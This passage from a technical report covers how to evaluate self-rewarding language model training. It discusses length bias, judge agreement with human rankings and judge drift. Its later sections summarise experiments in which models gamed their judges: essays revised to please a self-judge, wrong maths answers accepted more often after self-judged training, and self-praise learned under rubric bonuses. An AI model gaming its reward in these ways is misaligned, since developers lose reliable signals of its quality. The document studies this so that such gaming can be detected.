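The regression corrects GPT-4's votes. People's votes may need a similar correction, depending on how much people favour longer responses, and Hu and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They had GPT-4 write responses in three styles, which both people and GPT-4 compared with AlpacaEval's standard reference responses. They then repeated the comparison using references of similar length to the responses. All figures are win rates in percent.

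| Style requested | People | GPT-4, raw | GPT-4, length-controlled | People, similar length | GPT-4, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.81 | 15.96 | 35.16 | 29.56 | 28.44 |
| Detailed | 61.61 | 65.83 | 54.13 | 56.02 | 55.36 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.70 | 70.16 | 49.37 | 58.88 | 57.81 |

People strongly disliked the concise responses and liked the detailed ones. When the references were of similar length, the detailed style's lead over an even split was 6 points instead of 11.6, which suggests that length accounted for only part of the preference.

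Hu and colleagues conclude that the length-controlled rate is unreliable, because it differs from the human rate by 7 to 24 points while GPT-4's raw rate stays within about 5. That comparison is a little unfair, since the controlled rate estimates the result at equal length and the human votes in the first column compared responses of unequal length. The votes of people who saw responses of similar length are the better test, and the controlled rate differs from those by about 6, 2 and 10 points. These errors are smaller, but an error of 10 points could still hide a substantial decline.

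Larger collections of votes also show a preference for length. For *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train the same base model into an assistant, then let visitors compare the answers without seeing the assistants' names. The longer answer won 72 percent of 999 decisive votes. It won 57 percent of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81 percent when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

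These percentages overstate the effect of length itself, because the better assistants also tended to write more. After controlling for which model wrote each answer and for its formatting, Huang and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in relative length multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.18, which would raise an even chance of winning to about 54%. The interval around that estimate included 1, meaning no effect. In a second round of voting on retrained models, the factor was about 1.48, which would raise an even chance to roughly 60%, and the effect was clearly distinguishable from chance.

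The agents had retrained their models on the first round's votes. One model's typical answer grew from 61 tokens (word fragments) to 508, and the model closed most of its gap to a reference assistant trained by Nvidia. Training on human votes can therefore make answers longer too. But another model gained 98 rating points while its answers stayed the same length.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,293 decisive votes from a French government-backed comparison site. After they controlled for the model, formatting and vocabulary, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 8.3 percent higher odds of winning. The association was far stronger among short answers (44.6 percent) than among long ones (6.3 percent). This evidence suggests that people would reward the growth in length from M1 to M2 more than an equal increase later, when the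 responses are already long.

### Comparing iterations at equal length

The simplest way to separate length from quality is to show raters pairs of responses that are about the same length. Developers can sample several responses to each prompt from M1 and M3, then pair the M1 response and the M3 response that are closest in length. If people still prefer M3's, a difference in length cannot be the reason. But raters will mostly see M1's longest responses and M3's shortest, which aren't typical of either model.

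Alternatively, raters can judge ordinary responses, and developers can then group the votes by length difference. This works only if every group has enough votes. Dubois and colleagues tested a simple version, averaging the win rate over prompts where the model's response was longer and prompts where it was shorter. Their truncation trick raised that score by 40.8 points because so few responses fell in one of the groups. A human comparison of M1 and M3 from 2024 would have the same problem, since few of M3's responses would have been shorter than M1's.

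A logistic model uses all the votes at once. For a comparison of M3 with M1, it can be as simple as

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,\log_2\frac{L_3}{L_1}$$

where $P$ is the probability that a rater prefers M3's response, and $L_3$ and $L_1$ are the two lengths. The logarithm counts doublings: 0 for equal lengths, 1 when M3's response is twice as long. The number $b$ measures how much each doubling helps, and $a$ is M3's advantage at equal length.

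Take 300 invented votes with no ties:

| M3's response is | Votes | M3 wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| about as long | 60 | 27 | 45% |
| about twice as long | 160 | 96 | 60% |
| about four times as long | 80 | 58 | 72.5% |
| All | 300 | 181 | 60.3% |

M3's overall win rate is 60.3 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 55 to 66, but its whole lead in this example goes along with its longer responses. Fitting the model gives $b = 0.58$, so each doubling multiplies the odds of an M3 win by 1.8. It also gives $a = -0.19$, a win rate of 45 percent at equal length, with an interval of about 35 to 56. M3 might even be worse at equal length, but 300 votes are too few to tell. Using only the 60 equal-length votes gives a wider interval, 32 to 58, because it leaves out the information about the effect of length in the other 240.

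The estimate has some of the same problems as the automatic version. Prompts on which the two models write equally long responses may be unusual, perhaps mostly short factual questions, so M3's 45 percent on them could reflect the kind of prompt as much as the length. Adding a term for prompt type helps. Formatting needs its own term because longer responses tend to contain more lists and bold text. In Huang and colleagues' first round of voting, the number of list items had a larger estimated effect than length.

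Developers can fit the same model to the training judge's preferences on the same pairs. If doubling a response's length multiplies its odds of being preferred by 1.8 for people and by 4 for the judge, the judge overvalues length relative to people, and further training rounds will probably exploit the difference. A simpler check uses pairs that people called ties. *AudioJudge* (2025) used such pairs to test models that judge spoken responses, and all of them tended to prefer the longer response. The bias hardly affected the ranking of systems, since ties made up only about a fifth of the data. It could matter more in self-rewarding training, where the judge compares several responses from one model, many of them similar in quality.

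### When the extra length is real quality

A longer response may be longer because it is better. If M3 has learned to include a worked example or a warning about side effects, its responses will grow, people will rightly prefer them, and an adjustment for length will subtract part of a real improvement. Zilinskas and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own adjustments. Their data could mean that people prefer longer responses for their length or for their quality, and adjusting the ranking did not measurably improve its agreement with independent tests of ability. They recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

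Training on preferences can also improve responses while lengthening them. Hu and colleagues compared the 70-billion-parameter model TÜLU 2 before and after one DPO stage, during which its average response grew from 184 to 267 words. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model's win rate rose by 8.3 points against the standard references and 7.0 points against references of similar length. Most of the gain remained when lengths were similar, but the training did not use the model's own scores and the judge was not human.

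The objection is correct that an equal-length win rate cannot replace the raw one. Users receive the responses at their full length, so the raw human win rate better measures whether they benefit. The equal-length estimate helps explain why the raw rate rises. If M3 wins 60 percent of votes overall but 45 percent at equal length, its lead comes from the extra text, and developers need to find out whether that text is useful.

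Editing responses can show whether a judge prefers longer ones for their length or their content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested model judges on two kinds of edited pair, one in which the longer response was padded without adding information and one in which the shorter response was cut off. A judge that judges only by length would choose the longer response in both, while one that judges by content would choose it only when the shorter one was cut off. Three of the five judges favoured padding but also chose the complete response in at least 88 percent of the cut pairs. A fourth, Claude, slightly preferred the unpadded response and chose the complete one in 96 percent of the cut pairs.

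The same test works with human raters. An editor trims M3's responses to roughly M1's length, removing repetition before content, and raters compare the full and trimmed versions without knowing which is which. If they prefer the full version and can point to something useful that the trimmed one lacks, the extra length improved the response. If they are indifferent or prefer the trimmed version, M3 has learned to pad. Having the raters also compare some of M1's responses with padded versions shows whether they favor length itself.

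It takes less work to ask raters about length directly. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human preference ratings, has raters place each response on a scale from succinct to verbose, relative to what the prompt calls for. For a yes-or-no question, a plain "yes" is succinct, and a "yes" followed by a restatement and an explanation is verbose. The scale doesn't distinguish repetition from useful detail, so it has to be read alongside a separate rating of helpfulness. If verbosity climbs from M1 to M3 while helpfulness stays flat, the added text isn't helping. None of these checks will catch a judge that rewards wrong answers that are shorter than the correct one.

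## Checking the model's judgments against human rankings

The model's judging needs a separate test, because comparing responses from different iterations does not measure it. People rank several responses to each held-out prompt, and M1, M2 and M3 each score the same responses. Developers then compare each model's ranking with the human one.

The 2024 self-rewarding and meta-rewarding experiments both used rankings from Open Assistant, a public dataset of prompts, each with several human-written responses that people have ranked.

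### Measures of agreement

Suppose people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the judge scores them 4.7, 5.0 and 3.0. The judge's order is B, A, C.

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs that the judge orders as people did. If people rank three responses A, B, C and the judge ranks them B, A, C, the judge agrees with people on two of the three pairs, or 67 percent. Random guessing would give 50 percent on average.

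Exact match is the share of prompts on which the model ranks all the responses in the same order as the human judges. This prompt counts as a failure. A random order of three responses would match one time in six.

Spearman correlation compares the ranks:

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses and $d$ is the difference between a response's human rank and its rank from the judge. The judge ranks A and B one place away from their human ranks and gives C the same rank, so the squared differences add up to 2 and $r_s = 1 - 12/24 = 0.5$. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and random orders give 0 on average.

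| Judge's order | Pairwise agreement | Exact match | Spearman | Training pair (chosen over rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 100% | yes | 1 | A over C |
| B, A, C | 67% | no | 0.5 | B over C |
| A, C, B | 67% | no | 0.5 | A over B |
| B, C, A | 33% | no | −0.5 | B over A |
| C, B, A | 0% | no | −1 | C over A |

The second and third rows match on all three measures, but only the judge in the second row would train the model towards a response that people did not rank first. Yuan and colleagues therefore also report how often a response that the judge gave a perfect 5 was the one people ranked highest. The judge gave B a 5, but people ranked it second, so it counts as a miss.

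Developers also have to decide how to treat ties. If a judge gives equal scores on half of its pairs and orders 80 percent of the rest correctly, its agreement with the human rankings is 80 percent when they leave ties out, 65 percent when each tie counts as half correct, and 40 percent when ties count as errors.

### The 2024 self-rewarding results

Yuan and colleagues kept 541 Open Assistant examples for evaluation, with an average of 2.85 ranked responses per prompt. If each example is one response, the set has about 190 prompts. The supervised baseline in the table is the model fine-tuned without examples of judging.

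| Model | Pairwise agreement | Responses scored 5 that people ranked first | Exact match | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 65.1% | 39.6% | 10.1% | 0.253 |
| M1 | 78.7% | 41.5% | 13.1% | 0.279 |
| M2 | 80.4% | 44.3% | 14.3% | 0.331 |
| M3 | 81.7% | 43.2% | 14.3% | 0.349 |

Pairwise agreement with the human rankings rose in both self-rewarding rounds, by 3 points in total, although neither round included new examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that as a model gets better at following instructions in general, it also gets better at following the instruction to judge. Earlier fine-tuning on judging examples had added 13.6 points, and those examples contained human information because the researchers kept only the ones whose scores matched the human ranking.

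The share of perfect scores that went to people's first choice rose and then fell. This measure is the closest to what the training loop does, since training imitates the highest-scoring response, but its results are the least impressive. Prompts have an average of 2.85 responses, so a judge that gave 5s at random would give about 35 percent of them to people's first choice. M3 scored only 8 percentage points higher.

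M3's 81.7 percent pairwise agreement and 14.3 percent exact match are inconsistent unless the two measures treat ties differently. If every prompt had three responses and the judge never tied any, 81.7 percent pairwise agreement would require an exact match on at least 45 percent of prompts, and even random ordering would give slightly more than 14.3 percent. M3 probably gave many tied scores, which would prevent an exact match but lower pairwise agreement less. The trend from M1 to M3 is still informative if the counting method stayed the same, but the 81.7 percent shouldn't be compared with a figure from another paper.

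### Training the judge and testing it against people

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* used 190 Open Assistant prompts with 580 human-ranked responses, which may be nearly the same set. The judge's score for each response was the average of eleven judgments. The researchers also tested the judge on responses written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the starting model, because these are closer to what the judge sees in training. They had no human rankings of these responses, so they used GPT-4's verdicts instead.

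In one test, every judge scored the same 170 pairs, on which GPT-4 had given the same verdict whichever response came first. In the other, each judge ranked seven responses to a prompt, and GPT-4 compared the judge's best and worst. All figures are percentages, and ties count as half in the GPT-4 columns.

| Model | Agreement with people | With GPT-4, same 170 pairs | With GPT-4, self-chosen pairs |
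|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 62.81 | 55.95 | 55.80 |
| After fine-tuning on judging examples | 63.20 | 51.48 | 61.66 |
| Self-rewarding, round 1 | 63.04 | 56.54 | 55.17 |
| Self-rewarding, round 2 | 64.14 | 52.67 | 54.89 |
| Self-rewarding, round 3 | 60.23 | 55.65 | 61.13 |
| Self-rewarding, round 4 | 61.48 | 52.97 | 64.44 |
| Meta-rewarding, round 1 | 57.73 | 56.54 | 60.06 |
| Meta-rewarding, round 2 | 66.64 | 55.05 | 61.57 |
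| Meta-rewarding, round 3 | 63.35 | 58.63 | 63.43 |
| Meta-rewarding, round 4 | 62.96 | 57.44 | 64.50 |

The meta-rewarding judge's agreement with people fell in round 1, peaked in round 2 and then declined, ending just below its level before round 1. Its agreement with GPT-4 on self-chosen pairs also fell in round 1, from 61.66 to 60.06 percent, but rose in every later round. A developer who had only the second measure would have seen steady progress from round 2 onwards.

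The 2024 preprint of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* says that the improvement in human agreement "is not sustained over later training iterations". It suggests that the likely cause is distribution shift, meaning that the responses the model now writes differ from the human-written ones in the test. It also lists as a limitation the model's limited improvement in judging responses it did not write. The version published at EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference, omits both statements. It keeps the table of human agreement in an appendix, while the main text reports a notable increase in agreement.

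Distribution shift is a plausible cause of the fall in agreement with human rankings, since the loop trains the judge on the model's own responses and the human test uses other people's. But rounds 3 and 4 trained only the model's writing, so its judging may have worsened because it was no longer being trained. The self-rewarding run never trained its judging, and its agreement with people was also lower after rounds 3 and 4 than after round 2. The fall from 66.64 percent may also be partly sampling noise. Ties do not explain it, because agreement excluding ties fell by almost as much, from 68.33 to 64.82 percent.

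Ties matter more for the drop in round 1. Leaving them out raises agreement in that round from 57.73 to 61.98 percent. If ties count as half an agreement here too, the judge must have tied on about 35 percent of pairs, compared with about 9 percent before round 1 and after round 2. Roughly half of the drop therefore came from the increase in ties.

The rise in agreement with GPT-4 is also weaker evidence for judge training than it appears. By round 4, the self-rewarding run had reached 64.44 percent on self-chosen pairs without any judge training, almost the same as the meta-rewarding run. Each judge also picked its own pairs, so its agreement could rise if it picked responses further apart in quality, which are easier to order. That would be a benefit, since the loop trains on such pairs, but it would not mean the judge had become better at ordering any given pair. On the 170 common pairs,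 the meta-rewarding judge gained less than one point between rounds 1 and 4.

The human and GPT-4 columns differ in who judged the responses and who wrote them, so comparing the columns can't show which difference made the trends diverge. Human labels for the 170 pairs would have helped settle this. If the judge's agreement with people on those pairs had not fallen after round 2, distribution shift would be the better explanation. If it had fallen too, the judge would have got worse, or at least moved closer to GPT-4 than to people.

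### Warning signs in the judge's own scores

Some signs of trouble are visible without human labels. For example, the meta-rewarding judge's average score for the starting model's unchanged responses rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5.

When the average score is 4.7 out of 5, a perfect response can score only 0.3 above it. The judge partly offset this by giving fractional scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the instructions asked for whole points. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* notes that these fractions help to distinguish between good responses.

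The meta-judge is a likely cause of the rising scores. When it compared two judgments of the same response, it chose the one with the higher score 63.04 percent of the time in round 1 and 97.68 percent in round 2. Training on pairs in which the chosen judgment is almost always the more generous one makes generous judgments more likely. When the two scores were equal, the meta-judge chose whichever judgment came first 47.79 percent of the time in round 1 and 87.75 percent in round 2. By round 2, most of its verdicts could have been predicted from scores and order alone, by picking the higher score, or the first judgment if the scores were equal.

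The procedure corrects for position but not for score. According to the preprint, the remaining position bias prevented further improvement in round 3.

Yet the judge from round 2, trained on those heavily biased comparisons, agreed with people more than any other judge in the run. A judge can start giving much higher scores and still rank responses well, so rising scores are a reason to run the human check but can't replace it.

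Disagreement between a model's implicit preferences and its written judgments is another warning sign. DPO training gives the model an implicit preference for the response with the larger shift $s(y)$, meaning the one whose probability training has raised more. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* compared this preference with the model's written judgments in an ordinary self-rewarding run on Mistral-7B. On newly generated pairs, the two disagreed 49.53 percent of the time in the first round, 50.33 percent in the second and 52.47 percent in the third, which is about the rate expected by chance.

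Self-rewarding models also judged poorly on RewardBench, a fixed benchmark of response pairs with a labelled winner. Leaving out ties, their written judgments were right about 50 percent of the time for Mistral-7B and 60 percent for its instruction-tuned version. The gains that Yuan and colleagues found with a 70-billion-parameter model may not carry over to a weaker starting model.

### What a fixed ranking set misses

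Judge agreement depends on the responses as well as the judge. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) makes this explicit by defining accuracy relative to a distribution of response pairs. In the terms used here:

$$\text{agreement}(J, D) = \Pr_{(y,\,y')\sim D}\big[\,J \text{ orders } y, y' \text{ as people do}\,\big]$$

$J$ is the judge and $D$ is the source of the pairs. In training, the judge scores only what the current model writes, so a figure measured on other responses may be misleading.

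Suppose a judge orders 82 percent of ordinary pairs correctly, but only 45 percent of pairs in which one response is confident and wrong. If 5 percent of the pairs in the old ranked set are of this kind, the judge agrees with the human rankings on about 80 percent of that set. If the model then learns to write confidently wrong responses, and such pairs make up 40 percent of M3's, agreement on M3's responses is about 67 percent. Agreement on the old set stays at about 80 percent because the judge has not changed.

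Enlarging the old set would only measure the 80 percent more precisely. Similarly, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that in reward model training, estimates based on the starting model's responses are statistically inconsistent for the updated model, so more data of the same kind does not remove the error. It proposes giving more weight to old examples that the current model would be likely to write, then retraining the reward model.

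Developers could weight an old ranked set in the same way, but they would need to know how likely the original writer was to produce each response. They can calculate this for responses by M1, but not for Open Assistant's human-written ones.

Fixed sets are still useful for choosing a judge. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a later benchmark of reward models, found that its accuracy scores are a good guide to how well a model picks the best of several responses, which is also the first step of the self-rewarding loop. For training, it describes high accuracy as necessary but not sufficient, because results also depend on the training setup.

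A fixed set also isolates changes in the judge. *Who Drifted* uses a set of human-labelled items, called anchors, that the current judge keeps re-scoring. The items and their labels stay the same, so only a change in the judge can change the gap between its scores and the human labels. In one test, the method detected a switch to a different version of the judge model in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the system under evaluation. But because the anchors are fixed, they cannot detect the kind of drift that *PromptOps* describes, in which the judge stays the same and the cases change.

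### Ranking the current model's responses

The remedy is to collect fresh human rankings of what the current model writes. After each round, developers take held-out prompts, have the new model write several responses with the same settings as in training, and ask people to rank them. Every judge so far then scores the new responses along with the old ones. The figures below are invented:

| Judge | Agreement on M1's responses | On M2's responses | On M3's responses |
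|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 74% | 70% | 65% |
| M2 | 75% | 72% | 66% |
| M3 | 76% | 73% | 66% |

Each column compares the judges on the same responses, and in every column the later judges do at least as well as the earlier ones. A developer who ranked only M1's responses would see agreement rise from 74 to 76 percent. But each model trains on its own judgments of its own responses, and agreement on those falls from 74 to 72 to 66 percent, so the pairs that will train M4 contain more errors than the pairs that trained M2.

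Part of such a fall may be unavoidable. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), this kind of training tends to make a model's responses less varied. Similar responses are harder for anyone to rank. Developers can allow for this by having two people independently rank the responses to some prompts. If people agree with each other on 85 percent of M1's pairs but only 76 percent of M3's, the judge's decline mostly reflects harder pairs.

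Reinforcement learning from human feedback used newly collected human labels before self-rewarding training appeared. The 2022 paper used its best current model to gather new comparisons from crowd workers, added them to the existing data and trained new preference models on the mixture. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected data for its reward models every week and tested those models on sets built from Llama 2-Chat's outputs. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) trained a preference model on responses from several other language models, then compared its choices with those of human assessors on pairs of responses from the model it was meant to train.

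*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the repeated retraining of a conversational model already in public use, gives an idea of how quickly a fixed judge loses accuracy on newer data. Its reward models were right about 55 to 60 percent of the time on batches of chat preferences collected after their training data, and 50 to 55 percent of the time in interactive chats, which is barely better than guessing. The December 2024 reward model, whose training data included the newest batch, reached 74.2 percent on that batch of chat preferences. These were separate reward models trained on preference data, so the figures don't measure how quickly a self-rewarding judge would lose accuracy, but they are a strong reason to test on new material.

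Other recent experiments test the judge on current outputs without using human raters. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked a reward against an answer key on all 25,600 responses that a small model produced during a training run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the model had not learned to exploit it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used a larger reward model instead of human raters to provide preference labels for new responses. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) also used another reward model as the ground truth when it measured accuracy on examples from the training set. These methods allow far more measurements than people could make, but an answer key covers only questions with known answers, and a reward model used in place of human raters can make the same mistakes as the judge.

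The main obstacle to collecting fresh human rankings is the labour involved. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) says that repeatedly collecting preferences on the current model's responses is often intractable for human annotators, and proposes adapting the reward model to those responses instead. Checking a judge takes much less labour than training one, though, and developers can reduce it further by using the meta-rewarding experiment's method of testing a judge on pairs it chose itself, with people in place of GPT-4. The judge picks its best and worst response to each prompt, and a rater who doesn't know the scores says which is better. This takes one comparison per prompt, whereas ranking all seven responses would settle 21 pairs, and it directly estimates how many training pairs are ordered correctly. It can't compare judges on equal terms, since each picks different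 pairs, so developers still need complete rankings for some prompts.

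## Experiments in which judge scores rose and measured quality did not

The meta-rewarding judge's falling agreement with people suggests that its judging drifted, but doesn't show whether the responses got worse. Other experiments track both a judge's scores and a separate measure of quality while a model is optimized to raise the scores.

### Repeated revision of essays

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used one language model as both author and judge. They started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. The judge gave written feedback on each essay and scored it from 1 to 10 overall and on four criteria: conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style. The author then used the feedback to rewrite the essay. After five rounds, each essay had six versions, including the original.

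The model's weights never changed, so each version depended only on the text in the model's prompt. This was repeated revision rather than self-rewarding training, but the experiment is still relevant because the same model wrote and scored the essays, and human scores served as the ground truth.

Pan and colleagues hired 23 annotators, all native English speakers with a background in the humanities, and gave them the same scoring criteria as the model. Three annotators scored each essay. No annotator saw two essays from the same sequence of revisions, so nobody could reward a version for looking more polished than the last. The researchers ran every essay under four settings with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which gave 92 sequences per model.

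With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Conventions was the only criterion on which both sets of scores kept rising. On the others, human scores stopped improving after one round or fell towards the end.

In one sample run, the author made only small changes to an essay, rewording the opening and adding two general sentences about leadership at the end, and the judge raised its depth score from 7 to 9. In the next round the author returned the same text, and the judge lowered the depth score to 8 and the details score from 9 to 7. Single scores are therefore noisy, but the averages still clearly diverge.

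The gap was smaller with GPT-4. Its scores exceeded the human scores in the middle rounds, but the human scores rose again later. A comparison of only two models is weak evidence that more capable models are safer.

The results also depended on how many earlier rounds the author and judge could each see, which was either one or three. In the GPT-3.5 runs where both saw the same number, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and diverged more with three rounds than with one. When one saw more rounds than the other, the gap between judge and human scores was not statistically significant, but each setting had only 23 essays, so a moderate gap could have gone undetected.

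Pan and colleagues also had the same model score each essay without the conversation that had produced it. In the GPT-3.5 runs, those scores stayed close to the human scores. A judge in self-rewarding training also scores responses without seeing earlier rounds, so it would lack the shared conversation that widened the gap here, and any drift has to come from changes to the model's weights.

### An audit with hidden answers

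In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested a loop that updates the model's weights. The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B, an open model, on grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. In each iteration, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged every answer without seeing the correct one. DPO then used pairs of accepted and rejected answers to train the model to prefer the accepted ones. Each run lasted two iterations.

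A program measured quality by comparing the model's final answers to 1,319 test questions with the correct ones. Neither the judge nor the training process had access to the correct answers.

Averaged over three runs, the judge's pass rate (the share of answers it accepted) rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The gap between the two grew from about 51 percentage points before training to about 74 after. The drift is the roughly 23 points that the loop added, although Zhou emphasises the final gap.

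The gap depends on two kinds of error. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of right answers that it rejects. Accepted answers are either right or wrong, so:

$$\text{pass rate} = \text{accuracy}\times(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-\text{accuracy})\times\text{FPR}$$

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the gap:

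$$\text{gap} = (1-\text{accuracy})\times\text{FPR} - \text{accuracy}\times\text{FNR}$$

Zhou reports the error rates for one of the three runs, the one with the mildest effect. Applied to 1,000 answers, they give the following counts:

| | Right answers | Of these, accepted | Wrong answers | Of these, accepted | All accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 209 | 201 | 791 | 515 | 716 |
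| After training | 202 | 195 | 798 | 723 | 918 |

Before training, the FPR was 0.651 and the FNR 0.036, so the gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or 0.507. After training, the gap was 0.798 × 0.906 − 0.202 × 0.035, or 0.716. Rejected right answers hardly affect either figure. Almost all of the increase comes from the judge accepting 208 more wrong answers per thousand answers judged. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, reports that judges applying written criteria also fail mostly by accepting too much.

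Under this formula, the gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, because the FPR can't exceed 1. The gap can be at most 80 points for a model that is right 20 percent of the time and 16 points for one that is right 84 percent of the time.

Zhou deliberately lowered the model's accuracy in the main experiment by switching off its step-by-step reasoning, so the 74-point gap comes from a model working far below its ability. When the model could reason, it started at 83.6 percent accuracy on a variant of the problems and ended with a gap of only 8.6 points. Some tasks are hard enough to leave the same room for inflated scores even when the model can reason. On recent programming problems, a smaller Qwen3 model that reasoned freely passed the tests about 30 percent of the time before any training, and its pass rate by its own judgment was 27.5 points higher.

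A control run showed that DPO alone did not cause the inflation. Zhou kept the data and training method the same but rewarded answers that matched the correct one. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy barely changed. When the judge's verdict was the reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points in the same comparison and accuracy stayed flat.

Length doesn't explain the rise in judge scores either. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it accepted before, so a check on response length would have missed the problem. They were cleanly laid out but contained arithmetic errors.

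With another model, Gemma-3-12B, the effect appeared in three of five runs. The judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in those three and did not change significantly in the other two, while accuracy stayed flat in all five. A developer who ran this loop once could have concluded that it was harmless, which is a reason to check every run as well as the method.

Selection alone, without training, can produce the same kind of error. Zhou took 16 programs for each programming problem and kept the one the judge scored highest. Compared with picking one program at random, this widened the gap from 20 to 59 points but raised the share of working programs only from 27 to 29 percent.

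### Rewards that kept rising

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, also trained a model on GSM8K and checked its accuracy against the exact answers, but their results were much better at first. The reward was the log probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" In the main setup, the evaluator was the current version of the model being trained. Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to above 90 percent, almost as fast as when the reward came from the correct answers.

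When the researchers kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, with repeated final answers and empty assertions that the answer had to be correct. Nothing in the reward or accuracy during the early rounds had indicated that this would happen, so passing a check at that stage would not have shown that further training was safe.

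Adding evaluators did not prevent the collapse. Averaging scores from the model itself and three other models made the reward smoother, but accuracy eventually fell in the same way. Showing the evaluator the correct answer on some prompts did help. Accuracy stayed stable with answers on 10 percent of prompts and declined only slightly with answers on 1 percent. Because these answers were part of the training signal, developers would need separate questions to test the result.

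Rubric-based training, in which a model judge scores responses against written criteria, can damage a model without lowering its score on a popular benchmark. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a known flaw into the reward. One model judge scored the response, and a second added a bonus if the response had a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They used the first judge's score, without the bonus, as the ground truth. They call this score unbiased only in the sense that they added no bias to it, and it may still have its own biases.

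In six of eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus fell or levelled off. The researchers then tested the models on outside benchmarks. These are the results for models trained to follow instructions:

| Model | IFBench | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| Trained with no bonus | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
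| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| Bonus for a set format | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

The self-praise model scored worst of the five on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows verifiable instructions. It scored best, by a trivial margin, on Arena-Hard, where a model judge compares responses in pairs, so a developer choosing by Arena-Hard alone would have picked it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also favored the habits the model had learned.

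This did not always happen. The self-praise model trained on medical questions fell on Arena-Hard as well, from 10.3 to 8.5, and all three flawed models in the table scored lower on WritingBench than before. Testing on several different benchmarks is therefore more likely to reveal damage than testing on one, although they may all miss it.

The flaws also appeared at very different times. In the instruction-following runs, the model began exploiting the favoured words at around step 116, the format at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. It tended to exploit features sooner if they often accompanied good responses early in training. A check at step 300 would have found nothing wrong with the self-praise run.

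### Exact answers and human scores

Checking responses against exact answers costs far less than collecting human scores. Once the answers exist, a program can check thousands of responses after every iteration for almost nothing and get the same result each time. Pan and colleagues paid annotators 25 dollars an hour to evaluate 920 revised essays, with three annotators per essay, for a total of 2,760 ratings. Zhou checked the answers to all 1,319 test questions without human raters.

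A college essay has no correct answer for a program to check it against. Two good essays on the same subject may have almost no sentences in common, and a program can't detect whether a revision has made the writer sound less like a real person. It can check some features, such as grammar or word count, but these can be misleading. In the GPT-3.5 runs, human scores for conventions rose while scores for other qualities stalled or fell, so even a perfect grammar checker would have recorded steady progress.

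Developers also can't assume that a judge that is reliable on mathematics is reliable on essays. Error rates vary even between similar tasks. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3 percent of criteria on medical questions and 19.8 percent on science questions, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models. A rise in false positives on mathematics is a good reason to investigate the judge, but a flat rate doesn't show that the judge is reliable on other tasks.

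Zhou's formula also applies to open-ended responses if people supply the verdicts. Suppose raters mark 120 of 200 responses as acceptable and 80 as unacceptable. The judge accepts 110 of the first group and 60 of the second, so its pass rate is 85 percent, compared with 60 percent for the raters. The formula gives 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.083, or 0.25, which matches the difference between the two rates. The first term comes from the 60 responses that only the judge accepted, and reading those is the quickest way to learn what the judge overrates.

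### Whether an external judge can replace people

A stronger judge, or one from another company, could replace human ratings if it always detected when a model got worse. Two results support relying on such judges. GPT-4 ranked the 2024 self-rewarding models in the same order as human raters did, and in Dubois and colleagues' tests, its length-controlled win rates ranked 38 models almost exactly as public votes did.

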